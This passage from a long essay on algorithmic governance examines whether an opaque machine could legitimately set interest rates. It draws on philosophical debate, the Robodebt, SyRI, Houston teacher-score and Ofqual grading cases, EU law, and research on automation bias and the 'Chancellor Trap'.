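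Defending an opaque algorithm by its results works well for tax audits, because investigators can find out afterwards whether a suspect owed money. A legislature would need decades to judge a rate-setting algorithm by its record, and it would first have to decide how much unemployment to accept in exchange for lower inflation. Anyone who defends the algorithm by its results must also defend that decision. The builder was asking for a justification of this kind, so pointing to results does not remove the need to give one.

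### Chomanski's reply

In a reply to Danaher, the philosopher Bartek Chomanski treats a lack of understanding as a reason to think a decision less legitimate, but one that other considerations can outweigh.

Part of Chomanski's reply strengthens Danaher's case. He imagines a town that must consult its residents before changing a law, and holds the meeting somewhere reachable only by helicopter. Everyone is allowed to attend, but few can afford the trip. A government that publishes its algorithm and leaves citizens to learn the mathematics does something similar, and the burden falls hardest on those with the least money and time.

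In the rest of the reply, Chomanski is more critical of Danaher. He imagines a queen who judges criminal cases with ordinary human failings, such as being harsher when she is hungry. A sage who never explains her reasoning starts to advise the queen, and independent auditors find that the verdicts become more accurate. In one continuation, the queen develops an intuition for cases that she cannot put into words, and her accuracy rises further. In another, she reaches the same accuracy by deferring to the sage whenever they disagree. Chomanski argues that people who would welcome the queen's intuition have no good reason to object to her deference, since she cannot explain some of her verdicts in both versions.

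Chomanski also argues that human explanations are less informative than they look. He cites research in which judges said they weighed many factors when deciding on bail, but the prosecutor's recommendation predicted their decisions. Most voters don't study how officials reach decisions, because a single vote is unlikely to change anything. If few people understand government decisions now, they may have little to lose from algorithms, and Chomanski concludes that governments should look at whether algorithms improve outcomes.

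He is right to compare machines with real institutions rather than ideal ones. But his auditors can rank the queen and the sage because there is a fact about whether a defendant committed the crime, and no such fact settles how much unemployment a country should accept.

His point about voters is also weaker than it seems, because voters who never study a central bank's reasoning still benefit from the expert critics who do. Those critics have much less to examine when an opaque machine makes the decision.

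Danaher distrusts this reliance on critics because he fears that if experts must explain the algorithm to everyone else, rule by algorithm will turn into rule by experts. "Rule by experts" would fairly describe a single official body whose explanations nobody could check, but not a trade union's economist and a bank's economist who disagree in public, since neither can make anyone obey.

Citizens might also ask their own AI assistants to explain the machine. Danaher doubted this idea, partly because most people would depend on somebody else to build the assistant. He also pointed to chess teams of a person and a computer, in which strong human players could be a handicap because they second-guessed the computer too often. Even a better assistant would leave the builder with another verdict to take on trust if it only told him the machine was right. To help him, it would need to give him an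 argument that he or his union could check.

### Why people accept opaque experts

Human rate-setters are opaque too, and people often misreport their own motives. Danaher answers that deference to experts is a compromise that societies should end if they ever can. This position is consistent, but it is also an objection to today's central banks. The only reason he suggests for thinking a machine would be worse is that data-mining could widen the gap between experts and everyone else.

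A better answer starts by distinguishing two meanings of "reason". A reason can be whatever caused an official to vote as she did, which even she may not know. It can also be a consideration that supports the decision, which may be sound or unsound regardless of what caused her vote. When a governor says that the rate must rise because pay is growing by 6 per cent a year, economists can check the pay figures and ask whether productivity is growing as fast, without knowing whether she was really thinking about her reputation.

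The builder is owed reasons that support the decision, and people can give those without knowing their own minds perfectly. The research on judges is therefore less damaging than Chomanski suggests. Hidden motives still matter, because a biased official can always find a respectable argument, but critics can at least test that argument.

The same answer gives the machine's defenders some support. Officials could look for reasons for the rate it proposes and adopt that rate only if they found good ones. They would not need to know how the machine arrived at it, just as a mathematician can check a proof without knowing how its author thought of it. But the officials must be free to reject the rate, and they are not if the delegation is binding.

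### What agencies have to explain

In *Transparency and Algorithmic Governance* (2018), the legal scholars Coglianese and Lehr accept that agencies must give reasons but deny that an algorithm's opacity prevents them from doing so. They argue that an agency can meet this legal requirement by explaining the algorithm's purpose, design and basic functioning. They also expect technical progress to make machine-learning systems easier to explain.

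*Algorithmic Transparency for the Smart City* adds that governments should document what they wanted an algorithm to achieve, how they put it to use and how they tested whether it does its job. Contractors should tell the agency enough about how they developed it. According to the paper, publishing the code will usually be unnecessary.

A central bank could explain a good deal about its model without requiring anyone to trace a calculation through thousands of fitted numbers. It might publish a statement that the model is meant to bring inflation to 2 per cent within two years, that it was trained on data going back to 1970, and that its inflation forecasts missed by 0.8 percentage points on average in tests on data not used in training. The statement would be useful, and economists could dispute every part of it.

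But Coglianese and Lehr describe what American law demands, which may be less than a government owes its citizens. A legislature could lower the legal standard without weakening the builder's moral complaint.

Abiri suggests similar substitutes for when nobody can explain each output. Institutions could publish stable principles about what a system is meant to do and what it will not do, send short letters giving reasons for weighty decisions, and offer people a second look. Because he is concerned with whether people recognise authority as rightful, he judges these substitutes partly by whether people will find them credible. But people could find a well-written letter credible even if the reason it gives is bad.

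### Reasons for a system and reasons for one decision

Explaining a model's purpose, design and test results gives people reasons for adopting it, but the builder wants a reason for one decision. Reasons for adopting a system are sometimes enough. For example, a court that chooses jurors by lottery owes a juror evidence that the lottery is fair, but it doesn't owe her any further explanation of why it drew her name.

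Beckman, Hultin Rosenberg and Jebari take a position fairly close to this one. They accept that an opaque system can be legitimate if it is used within public institutions that do give reasons. The government must have public reasons for introducing it, and the bodies that hear appeals must not use such systems themselves. Borrowers and workers normally cannot appeal a rate decision, so in rate setting the system's legitimacy depends mostly on the reasons for introducing it.

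In a hypothetical case, a machine has set the policy rate for twenty years, and reviewers have judged 150 of its 160 decisions sound. In March, with inflation and unemployment both rising, it raises the rate from 4 to 5 per cent. The increase adds one percentage point to unemployment, or 300,000 people in a workforce of 30 million. One of them is a builder, and a minister tells him that the machine is right 94 per cent of the time.

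That is a reason to trust the decision, but it assumes that March was a normal month for the machine. Inflation and unemployment might have risen together before only eight of the 160 meetings, and the machine might have made the wrong decision at four of them. If March was another such month, the overall record would be a poor guide to whether the decision was right. Anyone could notice this problem, because both figures are public. But if the failures depended on an unusual combination of forty inputs, people might need to understand how the machine works to know that March was a risky month.

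Even if the machine was as reliable in March as in any other month, the builder could accept all its forecasts and still ask why lower inflation was worth 300,000 jobs. The minister can answer with the 94 per cent figure only if the reviewers had a view about how many jobs lower inflation is worth. The builder is then entitled to know what that view was and who chose it.

### The choice that accuracy leaves open

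In *The Ethics of Delegating Monetary Policy*, van 't Klooster argues that rate decisions involve moral choices on contested matters of public policy. He cites an estimate that raising the Fed's policy rate by one percentage point cuts industrial production by 4.3 per cent over two years. Prices don't respond in that time, then gradually fall to 6 per cent below where they would otherwise have been. Economists dispute the size of these effects, but if the timing is right, some people lose their jobs well before anyone benefits from lower inflation.

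Central banks have chosen differently between limiting inflation and protecting employment. When the pound fell after Britain's 2016 vote to leave the European Union, the Bank of England expected inflation to exceed its target. It accepted the overshoot, arguing that preventing it would have put 250,000 more people out of work. After German reunification, the Bundesbank refused to let inflation rise, and a deep recession followed. Better forecasts could have helped both banks predict the consequences of each option, but the banks would still have had to decide which consequences they preferred.

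Van 't Klooster also says that monetary policy has no clear distributional pattern, because its many effects pull in different directions. A woman can lose her overtime after a rate rise but earn more on her savings. So nobody can claim that rate rises always favour the rich or always favour the poor. But that does not make any single decision neutral, since the builder has still lost his job and somebody with secure work and savings has probably gained.

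Van ’t Klooster allows for unelected experts to make such choices. He rejects the view, which he attributes to the economist Paul Samuelson, that elected governments must always be able to reverse what unelected experts decide. He argues that banning such delegation would itself take a choice away from voters. He asks governments to justify delegation by weighing the control they give up against any improvement in the quality of policy. That quality includes transparency and accountability as well as economic results, and depends on whether the decision-makers are motivated by the right goals.

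A government could try to make this case for an algorithm, but it would have to defend how the algorithm weighs jobs against stable prices. It can hardly do so if the algorithm learned that trade-off from old data and nobody can say what the trade-off is.

The legislature could instead fix the trade-off in law. Take the loss function used earlier,

L = (π − 2)² + λy²,

where λ is again the weight on keeping output near its potential. Suppose forecasters expect 3.5 per cent inflation and output at its potential if the rate stays at 4 per cent. If it rises to 5 per cent, they expect 2.5 per cent inflation and output 1.5 per cent below potential. Keeping the rate gives a loss of 2.25, and raising it gives 0.25 + 2.25λ. The rise is better whenever λ is below about 0.89.

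If the legislature has set λ at 0.5, the rise gives a loss of about 1.4, so it is justified. The builder's union can dispute this without inspecting the algorithm. With that weight and the same inflation forecasts, the rise is justified only if it leaves output less than 2 per cent below potential. If the union shows that the shortfall is more likely to be 2.5 per cent, the rise is not justified. If the union accepts the forecasts but thinks λ should be 1, it can take that argument to the legislature.

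The calculation is a reason for one decision. It connects the rate to a law and to disputed facts, as the principle of publicity requires, but it does not explain what happened inside the machine. The forecasts could come from a separate model, although somebody would have to defend them. A single weight on output does not account for who loses work, so legislators would still have to decide whether to compensate those workers.

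### How far the argument reaches

When a public institution imposes a contested sacrifice, it owes the people who bear it a justification. They, or critics acting for them, must be able to test that justification, and the decision must be open to change if the justification fails. This does not make every opaque decision illegitimate. Nobody is owed a reason for the result of a fair lottery, and officials can justify an interest rate without knowing how an algorithm arrived at it.

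Binding delegation to an opaque model that has learned its own trade-off fails on both counts. Publishing a weight in law would give people something to test, but the machine's decisions still wouldn't be fully justified if they stood regardless of the result. Chomanski is right that this is a matter of degree. If human rate-setters had caused a run of disasters, citizens might reasonably accept less explanation for much better results. Somebody would still have to persuade them that the results were better, and by enough to justify the lack of explanation.

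The argument does not apply to a machine that only forecasts inflation, as the ECB's does, or to one that recommends a rate that officials adopt for their own reasons. It also does not apply to a binding Taylor rule, which people may object to as rigid but which is not opaque, because anyone can read its weights. Letting a machine's rate take effect by default is acceptable only if officials examine each rate and could realistically stop it.

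Today's committees don't fully meet the standard either. The FOMC doesn't publish how much unemployment it would accept to lower inflation by a percentage point. But its members must argue for each decision in public, and a member whose argument turns out to be wrong can vote differently at the next meeting.

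## How courts and inquiries have dealt with automated public decisions

A moral claim to a testable reason helps a builder or a borrower only if somebody can enforce it. No court is known to have ruled on an automated system that sets interest rates, but courts, inquiries and, in one case, a minister have dealt with systems that decided who owed the state money, who was suspected of fraud, which teachers might lose their jobs and which grades pupils received.

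### Robodebt

Between July 2015 and November 2019, the Australian government used an automated scheme, nicknamed Robodebt, to recover benefits it believed it had overpaid. Benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the scheme took their income for a longer period, such as a year, from the tax office and averaged it across the fortnights. If this average was higher than the income the person had reported, they had to explain the difference or the scheme recorded a debt.

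A student might live on benefits and earn nothing for 13 fortnights, then work for the other 13 at A$2,000 a fortnight. She would earn A$26,000 in the year, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. That average would make it look as if she had hidden A$1,000 of income in each of the 13 fortnights when she truthfully reported none.

This method is easy to follow because it only requires dividing by 26. But the government used it to claim at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, an average of roughly A$4,070 each, and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021). The judge called this a "massive failure of public administration", because it should have been obvious that many people on benefits have casual or irregular work.

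Government lawyers had raised the problem in late 2014, before the scheme began. The proposal that went to cabinet the next year did not mention averaging and falsely said that the way of assessing income would stay the same. The Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed benefit decisions, later rejected averaging many times. The department did not appeal against those rulings, including several that the tribunal member Terry Carney made in 2017, and it kept using the method. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* reported that an appeal would have made the cases public.

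Deanna Amato, a local government worker, brought the case that settled the matter. Centrelink, the benefits agency, claimed A$2,754 from her, sent eight letters to an address she had left, and took her whole tax refund of A$1,709.87. After she sued, Centrelink checked her actual earnings with her former employer and her bank. The overpayment came to A$1.48, according to Victoria Legal Aid's *Explainer* (2019). The government conceded in November 2019, before the hearing, that it had acted unlawfully.

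The government repaid the money and added A$112 million in compensation under a settlement that the court approved in 2021. The judge then saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry that can compel people to give evidence, later uncovered thousands of documents, many of which the claimants' lawyers had never seen. The claimants reopened the case and alleged that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been reckless about whether it was.

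In June 2026 the Federal Court of Australia approved a further settlement of up to A$548.5 million in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026). Those who can claim include people who became mentally ill after the death of someone close to them, if a Robodebt contributed to that death. The scheme has cost the government more than A$2.4 billion, according to The New Daily's *Robodebt settlement approved* (2026). The government had promised that the budget package that launched the scheme would save A$1.7 billion.

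The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that people affected by automated decisions have a clear route to review, that departments explain the process in plain language, and that independent experts have access to the rules and algorithms. The government accepted all of the commission's formal recommendations in full or in principle, according to Victoria Legal Aid's *Learning from the failures of Robodebt*. But in *NACC's report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families* (March 2026), the Australian MP Kate Chaney was still calling for a law to govern automated decisions.

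### SyRI

The Dutch state's fraud-detection system, SyRI, may have been almost as simple as Robodebt, but nobody outside the government could tell. It combined up to 17 categories of data, including tax, housing and work records. The state's lawyers said that the system gave points for each warning sign, with more for rarer signs, and picked out people whose total passed a threshold. One example from the legislative papers was a person with several lock-up garages who registers several vehicles within a short time. Analysts then checked the matches. The state could keep people who were still under suspicion on a register for two years without telling them.

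The lawyers described the model as a "simple decision tree", but they refused to disclose the warning signs it used, because people could then adapt their behaviour. Brunnermeier gives much the same reason for central banks to be less open with traders. The judges found that without seeing the model, they could not check whether it was simple or rule out that it targeted people because they were poor or had an immigrant background.

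The Hague District Court accepted that welfare fraud was a serious enough problem to justify linking records. But in February 2020 it ruled that the law behind SyRI, the system that linked them, violated the right to private life because the system was "insufficiently transparent and verifiable" (*SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*, 2020). The ruling left the law without binding effect.

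Civil society groups, a trade union federation and two writers had brought the case. The court ruled almost two years after the summons and six years after the law took effect. It mentioned five SyRI projects under that law, and the state confirmed that it had used SyRI only in what it called problem districts. The court's reasoning did not depend on how many residents the projects covered or on whether SyRI had wrongly accused anyone. Rotterdam and other municipalities had already stopped using the system in 2019, and the state did not appeal, according to Privacy First, a campaign group and one of the claimants.

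### Houston's teacher scores

The school district in Houston, Texas, which had roughly 12,000 teachers, bought scores for many of them from the software company SAS. The scoring system was both complex and secret. SAS's model predicted pupils' test results from their earlier ones and attributed the difference between the actual and predicted results to their teacher. If it predicted an average of 70 points and the class averaged 66, the teacher would start from about −4. The model then adjusted that figure using the results of many other pupils and teachers. In 2012 the district set a goal of removing 85 per cent of the teachers rated ineffective on these scores.

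Seven teachers and their union sued the school district in 2014. SAS treated its code as a trade secret, the district did not verify the scores, and teachers could not recalculate their own. The district had told them it could not correct one score without paying to rerun the whole analysis, which might change everyone else's scores.

In May 2017 a federal judge ruled in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* that part of the teachers' claim could go to trial. The judge found that the teachers had a legally protected interest in their jobs, and that a jury could find it unfair to dismiss them over a score that nobody could check. The judge rejected their other argument, that the scores were too irrational to use. The district settled that October, agreeing not to dismiss teachers over scores they could not verify, and paid $237,000 towards legal costs.

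Unlike Amato, who could prove that her debt was wrong, the Houston teachers could prove only that they had no way to check whether their scores were wrong, and this was enough to let their case proceed. Of the four complaints, theirs is the closest to one a citizen might make about an opaque algorithm that sets interest rates. But the law protected the teachers' jobs, whereas nobody has a legal right to a particular interest rate.

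### England's exam grades

In 2020 the pandemic led the British government to cancel England's school exams, and the exam regulator, Ofqual, had to produce grades without them. Teachers sent in a predicted grade for each pupil and ranked the pupils in each subject. For larger classes Ofqual's algorithm used the ranking but not the predicted grades. It calculated the share of a school's pupils who should get each grade as

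P = C + r(q − p).

C is the share of the school's pupils who got that grade in recent years. The terms q and p are predictions of that share for this year's pupils and past years' pupils, respectively, based on national patterns and the pupils' earlier exam results. The term r is the fraction of this year's pupils whose earlier results Ofqual had.

Suppose 10 per cent of the pupils who took history at a school in past years got the top grade, A*. Ofqual has earlier results for all of those pupils and for this year's class, and national patterns predict that 8 per cent of the past pupils and 13 per cent of this year's would get an A*. The share of this year's class given an A*, P, is then 10 + (13 − 8) = 15 per cent. In a class of 20, the top three pupils get an A* and the fourth does not, however good she is.

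On 13 August about 39 per cent of grades in England's A-levels, the exams on which university places depend, came out lower than teachers had predicted. That was around 280,000 grades. Many of the lower grades were probably fair, since teachers' predictions were generous overall. But the fourth pupil in the history class could rightly object that the results of older pupils had limited her grade. Pupils protested, and some prepared to go to court. On 17 August the education secretary and Ofqual gave way and awarded every pupil the teacher's grade if it was higher. The share of A-levels at grade A or above rose to about 38 per cent, from about 25 per cent a year earlier.

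### What made the challenges succeed

Complexity does not explain how long each system lasted. Robodebt used the simplest arithmetic and ran for more than four years. The exam algorithm, which Ofqual described in a published technical report of more than 300 pages, was harder to follow, but its results stood for only four days. Pupils all got their grades on the same morning and could compare them, whereas people with a Robodebt opened their letters alone while ministers talked publicly about a crackdown on welfare cheats. Four cases are too few to prove that this made the difference, but they suggest that a readable formula is little protection if the people it harms cannot find each other or get a hearing.

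In three of the cases, particular people could point to a debt, a threatened job or a lost grade and show what was wrong with how the system had treated them. They also found somebody with the power to stop the system. Carney and his colleagues on the tribunal, though, could set aside one person's debt but could not end the scheme. In the SyRI case, the claimants did not need to find a person whom SyRI had falsely accused, because everyone whose records the state could link had a right to private life.

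### Why a borrower has no such case

Suppose a machine with binding authority raises the policy rate by a quarter of a percentage point, and a woman with a $300,000 variable-rate mortgage has to pay $582 more a year. She goes to court, as Amato did.

A borrower who challenges an interest rate decision in court must first persuade the judges that it concerns her in particular. This is difficult because payments have gone up for everyone with a similar loan. In *Bi-Metallic Investment Co. v. State Board of Equalization* (1915), the US Supreme Court considered an order that raised the taxable value of all property in Denver by 40 per cent. The Court held that a property owner had no right to a hearing, because when a rule affects everybody, people protect themselves through their power over those who make it. EU courts likewise require most private claimants who challenge a general measure to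 show that it affects them individually.

Someone who challenges an interest rate decision in court needs a legal entitlement as well as standing. Amato had one because Australian law based her benefit on her actual fortnightly income, but no law requires the policy rate to be 4 per cent rather than 4.25.

A borrower challenging an interest rate also needs evidence of what the rate should have been. Amato's employer and bank had records of what she had earned, but no record contains the correct interest rate, which depends partly on how much unemployment a society will accept in exchange for lower inflation. A class action would not help, because every borrower would bring the same figures for inflation and jobs, whereas each of the 433,000 people with Robodebts could bring their own payslips.

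Finally, the court has to be able to remedy a wrong decision. It could cancel Amato's debt without taking anything from another benefit recipient, and the minister could give every pupil the higher of two grades. A policy rate can't be remedied this way because the same rate applies to borrowers, who benefit when it is lower, and savers, who benefit when it is higher.

In *Raichle v. Federal Reserve Bank of New York* (1929), an investor complained that the Bank had pushed up interest rates and so reduced the value of his shares. The American appeal court thought that reviewing such decisions would place an "unthinkable burden" on a banking system, and that the money market would usually have changed before judges could reach a verdict.

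Judges could still recognise some faults without knowing the right interest rate, such as a central bank feeding the machine last year's unemployment figures by mistake or handing over the decision without legal authority. But someone with the right to sue would have to bring the case. The Supreme Court also told the Denver property owner that people can rely on their power over those who make the rule. That is less reassuring if the rule comes from a machine that elected politicians cannot understand.

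The Knight Institute's *The Democratic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* argues that democracies should treat AI systems mainly as public policies, and ask how they distribute resources and respect rather than whether they violate individual rights. This approach suits interest-rate decisions much better than lawsuits do. But it leaves oversight to legislators and regulators, who would have to understand the algorithm's trade-offs well enough to judge them.

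### Credit scores and the limits of European law

The EU has some of the most detailed law on automated decisions. Article 22 of its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has exceptions for contracts, consent and decisions authorised by law. The Dutch judges left open whether SyRI broke this rule. The EU's Court of Justice has since strengthened the protection in two cases about credit scores.

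A lender turned down a loan applicant after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA said that it had only supplied the score and that the lender had made the decision. In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the lender would be unable to explain the score and the agency would not have to. If the same reasoning applied to interest rates, a machine's recommendation would count as the decision whenever a committee approved it as a matter of course.

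The second case began when an Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. In February 2025 the Court held that the customer could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles the firm actually applied to the customer's data. A complex formula would not be enough, because the customer might not understand it, but it might be enough to explain how different personal data would have changed the result. The SyRI judges had to rule without seeing the model, but under this judgment a firm that claims the details are a trade secret must show them to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

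Neither ruling helps the woman with the mortgage. Article 22 protects a "data subject", the person the data relate to. A rate-setting machine would normally work from national figures for prices, jobs and output, and the GDPR does not apply to statistics from which nobody can identify an individual. Her bank's decision to refuse her a loan could fall under Article 22, because it uses her income and payment history. Her bank also draws strongly on the policy rate, but she cannot use the SCHUFA ruling to extend the protection to that rate, because it is not a judgement about her. The ECB is subject to a separate data protection law for EU institutions, which has an almost identical rule.

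The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024. Its strictest duties, such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight, apply mainly to "high-risk" uses that the Act lists under eight headings. The list includes grading pupils, evaluating or dismissing workers, scoring people's creditworthiness, and granting or reclaiming public benefits. It does not include setting interest rates or any other general economic decision. The Act's right to an explanation depends on the same list. The European Commission can add uses to the list, but only under the existing headings, so covering monetary policy would take new legislation.

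The Act's preamble also leaves out software that only carries out rules written entirely by people. That would exclude a Taylor rule, though anyone can read one. It would probably also exclude a European version of Robodebt, even though reclaiming benefits is on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

### The German judges and the ECB

German judges have demanded reasons for a monetary decision. From March 2015 the ECB and the euro area's national central banks bought public-sector bonds to raise inflation towards the target, and by November 2019 they had bought about €2.1 trillion worth. Around 1,750 people challenged the purchases in Germany's Federal Constitutional Court. They did not have to prove that the purchases had cost them money, because they relied on their right to vote. They argued that their votes for the German parliament would count for less if the ECB used powers that parliament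 had never transferred to it.

On 5 May 2020 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled, by seven votes to one, that the European Central Bank (ECB) had exceeded its powers in its bond-buying programme. The judges objected that the ECB had not shown that it had weighed its inflation aim against the effects on savers, tenants, homeowners, weak companies and government borrowing. They did not say that the purchases were harmful or the wrong size. Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, would have to stop taking part unless the ECB's Governing Council gave a comprehensible justification within three months. The EU's Court of Justice had approved the programme in 2018, but the German judges called its reasoning incomprehensible and refused to follow it.

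The ECB said that it answered to the EU's Court of Justice and the European Parliament, not to a national court. But the Governing Council discussed the costs and benefits of the purchases at its June meeting and published an account of the discussion. It also let the Bundesbank give internal documents, some of them confidential, to the German government and parliament. On 2 July the German parliament voted that these steps met the German court's demand, and the Bundesbank kept buying. In 2021 the German court rejected requests to enforce its judgment further.

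Many lawyers and economists thought the judges had overreached. EU law would mean different things in different countries if each national court could reject a ruling of the Court of Justice. The European Commission began legal proceedings against Germany, but dropped them in December 2021 after the government promised to respect the primacy of EU law. Economists objected that monetary policy works through its effects on savers and borrowers, so these are not side effects. Gertrude Lübbe-Wolff, one of the German court's judges, had warned in an earlier case about ECB bond-buying in 2014 that courts trying to uphold the law can exceed their powers.

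The legal objection is strong, since national courts are supposed to leave that verdict to the Court of Justice. The worry about unqualified judges is weaker, because a court can ask whether officials weighed savers' losses without deciding how much those losses should count. But the three-month deadline was more than a request for reasons, because it threatened to stop the Bundesbank's purchases. The reasons changed little. The programme continued, and the public never saw some of the documents.

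Similar claimants might have a stronger case against automated rate-setting in the euro area, because the ECB's statute gives decisions on key interest rates to the Governing Council. In 2020 the council could respond within weeks because its members could discuss the trade-off and vouch for their answer. If the council were bound to follow an opaque model, its members could publish their own arguments for the model's rate, but they could not show that anyone had weighed savers' losses before the rate took effect.

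## When democratic control becomes an empty ceremony

If a council publishes its own arguments for an interest rate it could not have refused, its decision only looks accountable. The same could happen to a whole political system. Democracy becomes an empty ceremony when people still vote, legislators still hold hearings and the law still gives them power over the decision, but none of this affects the result. There is no public sign that any central bank has reached this point, so most of the evidence about how it could happen comes from cockpits, hospitals and welfare offices.

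### A test for democratic control

Democratic control is an empty ceremony unless the decision, or the rule behind it, would change if voters or legislators wanted something else steadily enough to win an election or pass a law. The change must also go the way they wanted. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues in *On the People's Terms* (2012) that control is influence with a direction. Protesters who frighten a central bank into an unpredictable move have influenced it without controlling it.

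Ordinary delegation passes the test because of the words "or the rule behind it". Americans who wanted an interest rate cut in September 2026 didn't get one, but their representatives could still have changed the Fed's mandate or appointed new governors as seats became vacant.

Capture by an interest group is a different failure. A central bank captured by commercial banks would change the rate if those banks changed their minds, whereas in an empty ceremony the rate may not depend on what anyone now wants. To measure whose wishes affect policy, Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page (2014) compared 1,779 proposed changes to American policy with opinion polls. They found that average citizens' views had almost no separate effect after allowing for the views of richer people and organised groups. In 2017 Branham, Soroka and Wlezien replied that the rich and the middle class had agreed on about nine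 in ten of these proposals, and that the middle class got its way on nearly half of the rest. So voters who get the policy they want may be getting it only because somebody more powerful wants it too.

A legislature can also abolish its own powers openly. That ends democratic control, but everyone can see that it has ended.

### Three countries with the same interest rate

Three hypothetical countries, Alder, Birch and Cedar, each have a machine that sets the policy rate, currently 4.5 per cent, and a parliamentary committee that questions the central bank governor twice a year. Most members of each parliament would prefer 4 per cent, but no parliament has ever overruled its machine.

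Alder's parliament can change the machine's goal by law. It also employs economists who run a second model and could use it to set the rate next month. Birch's parliament has the same legal powers but no such economists or second model, and only the foreign company that built the machine can alter it. Cedar's parliament gave up its power over the rate in a published law ten years ago, but it still holds the hearings.

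A small model shows how the same rate can have different causes. Let d be the rate that the people who maintain the machine would choose if nobody could stop them. Let v be the rate parliament wants, and c the gap it will put up with before overruling the machine is worth the trouble. If d is above v and the maintainers know parliament's limits, they will adjust the machine so that the rate is

r = min(d, v + c).

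In Alder, d is 5 and c is 0.5, so the maintainers settle for 4 + 0.5 = 4.5 per cent. In Birch, overruling the machine would mean setting rates with almost no information, so c is 3. The maintainers want 4.5 per cent and get it, because parliament would not act until the rate reached 7 per cent. In Cedar, the maintainers also want 4.5 per cent, and nobody can stop them from setting it.

Then unemployment rises, and each country elects a parliament that wants a rate of 3 per cent.

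| Country | Parliament's legal power over the rate | Rate before the election | Rate after the election |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | Yes | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| Birch | Yes | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Cedar | No | 4.5 | 4.5 |

Democratic control is an empty ceremony in Birch, where citizens will probably blame their members of parliament for ignoring them and elect new ones, who will be just as constrained. Cedar's citizens at least know what they have lost and can campaign to get it back. Birch's parliament still has some power, because the maintainers would have to come down to 4 per cent if it wanted a rate of 1 per cent. Its control becomes emptier as c grows.

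Neither Alder's parliament nor Birch's has ever used its override. Alder's has never needed to, because the threat of an override alone keeps the rate half a point below what the maintainers would like. In the 1930s the political scientist Carl Friedrich called this the rule of anticipated reactions. An unused power may therefore be effective or worthless. An investigator would learn more by asking whether Birch's parliament has ever worked out its own rate, and how soon it could put one into effect, than by counting overrides.

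A parliament can slowly become like Birch's without voting to do so, as c rises or as its members stop forming views that differ from the machine's.

### Why people stop disagreeing with a machine

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should make people doubt it. In a 1999 experiment, the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick asked students to monitor gauges during a simulated flight. Some students had a computer that warned them of problems and was usually right. When it failed to warn them of a problem the gauges showed, they responded only about 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students without the computer. When it recommended a wrong action, they took it about 65 per cent of the time, although reliable gauges contradicted it.

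Automation bias may affect central bankers as well as students. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey found in a 2010 review that it also affects experts, and teams as well as individuals, and that training and instructions did not prevent it.

Other experiments suggest that people do not favor algorithms over human advice. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) gave nearly 2,900 people in the Netherlands, including 1,345 civil servants, advice from either an algorithm or a human expert. Participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues (2015) found that people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes often preferred a human forecaster, even when they had seen the algorithm outperform the human.

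These results are consistent with each other if people trust a machine until they see it fail. If so, officials would have few occasions to lose trust in a machine that sets interest rates, because there is no correct rate to compare with the rates it sets.

Many governments nevertheless rely on human review to make algorithms safe. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and concluded that people mostly can't do what the policies require. He also thinks the policies do harm, because having a reviewer makes a faulty system look acceptable and lets the agency and the seller pass the blame to the reviewer. The EU's AI Act, which does not cover interest rates, requires that people overseeing high-risk systems be able to stay aware of automation bias, but Parasuraman and Manzey's evidence suggests that awareness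 will not be enough to prevent it.

Green's criticism is strongest where a clerk has minutes to check each case. A rate-setting committee has several weeks and a large staff for each decision, so it has a much better chance of reviewing a machine properly, provided its members have some reason to look for errors.

### The Chancellor Trap

Officials may also have good personal reasons to approve an output they doubt. Niu (2026) points out in *The Chancellor Trap* that someone who wrongly overrules a machine takes all the blame, while someone who makes a mistake by following it can point to the machine's good record.

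Suppose a committee member would suffer 10 units of blame for wrongly overruling the machine and 2 for wrongly following it. If she thinks the machine is wrong with probability p, overruling it carries less expected blame only when 10(1 − p) is less than 2p, or when p is above 83 per cent. If she is 70 per cent sure the machine is wrong, she will still vote for its rate.

Niu uses the history of imperial China to explain how power can shift without any change in titles. In 1380 the first Ming emperor abolished the office of chief minister so that he could rule directly. Neither he nor his successors could read everything that arrived from the provinces, so secretaries began attaching a slip to each document with a proposed reply. Only the emperor could approve a reply, which he did in red ink. Approving a draft took a stroke of the brush, but rejecting it meant rereading the file and composing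 a new answer. According to Niu, the secretaries' drafts effectively became the decisions.

The emperors also depended on whoever decided what they read. Under the earlier Tang dynasty, court eunuchs who carried messages gained the power to choose which reports arrived first. If news of a famine came after the emperor had approved a military campaign, it could not affect his decision. Software that searches a central bank's files and passes a few documents to a committee makes a similar selection. Members can question what they receive, but they may not know that the software left out a paper on rising layoffs because it ranked eleventh and only the top ten were passed on.

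The emperor may have remained in charge while approving nearly every draft, because secretaries who wanted to keep their posts had reason to propose what they thought he would accept. Alder's unused override raises the same problem. Frequent approval is a reason to investigate whether the drafter rules, but it doesn't prove it.

Niu's modern example is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority used an algorithm that counted dual nationality among the signs of possible fraud. Officials could in theory review each file, but once the algorithm had marked a parent as high risk, they could hardly undo the presumption of guilt. Niu also compared countries between 2016 and 2024 and found that those with more capable and more digital governments had fewer publicly recorded AI failures, after allowing for the growth of their AI sectors. Niu suggests that efficient offices absorb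 failures before the public hears of them. Capable governments may also simply make fewer mistakes, and a count of public incidents can't separate the two explanations.

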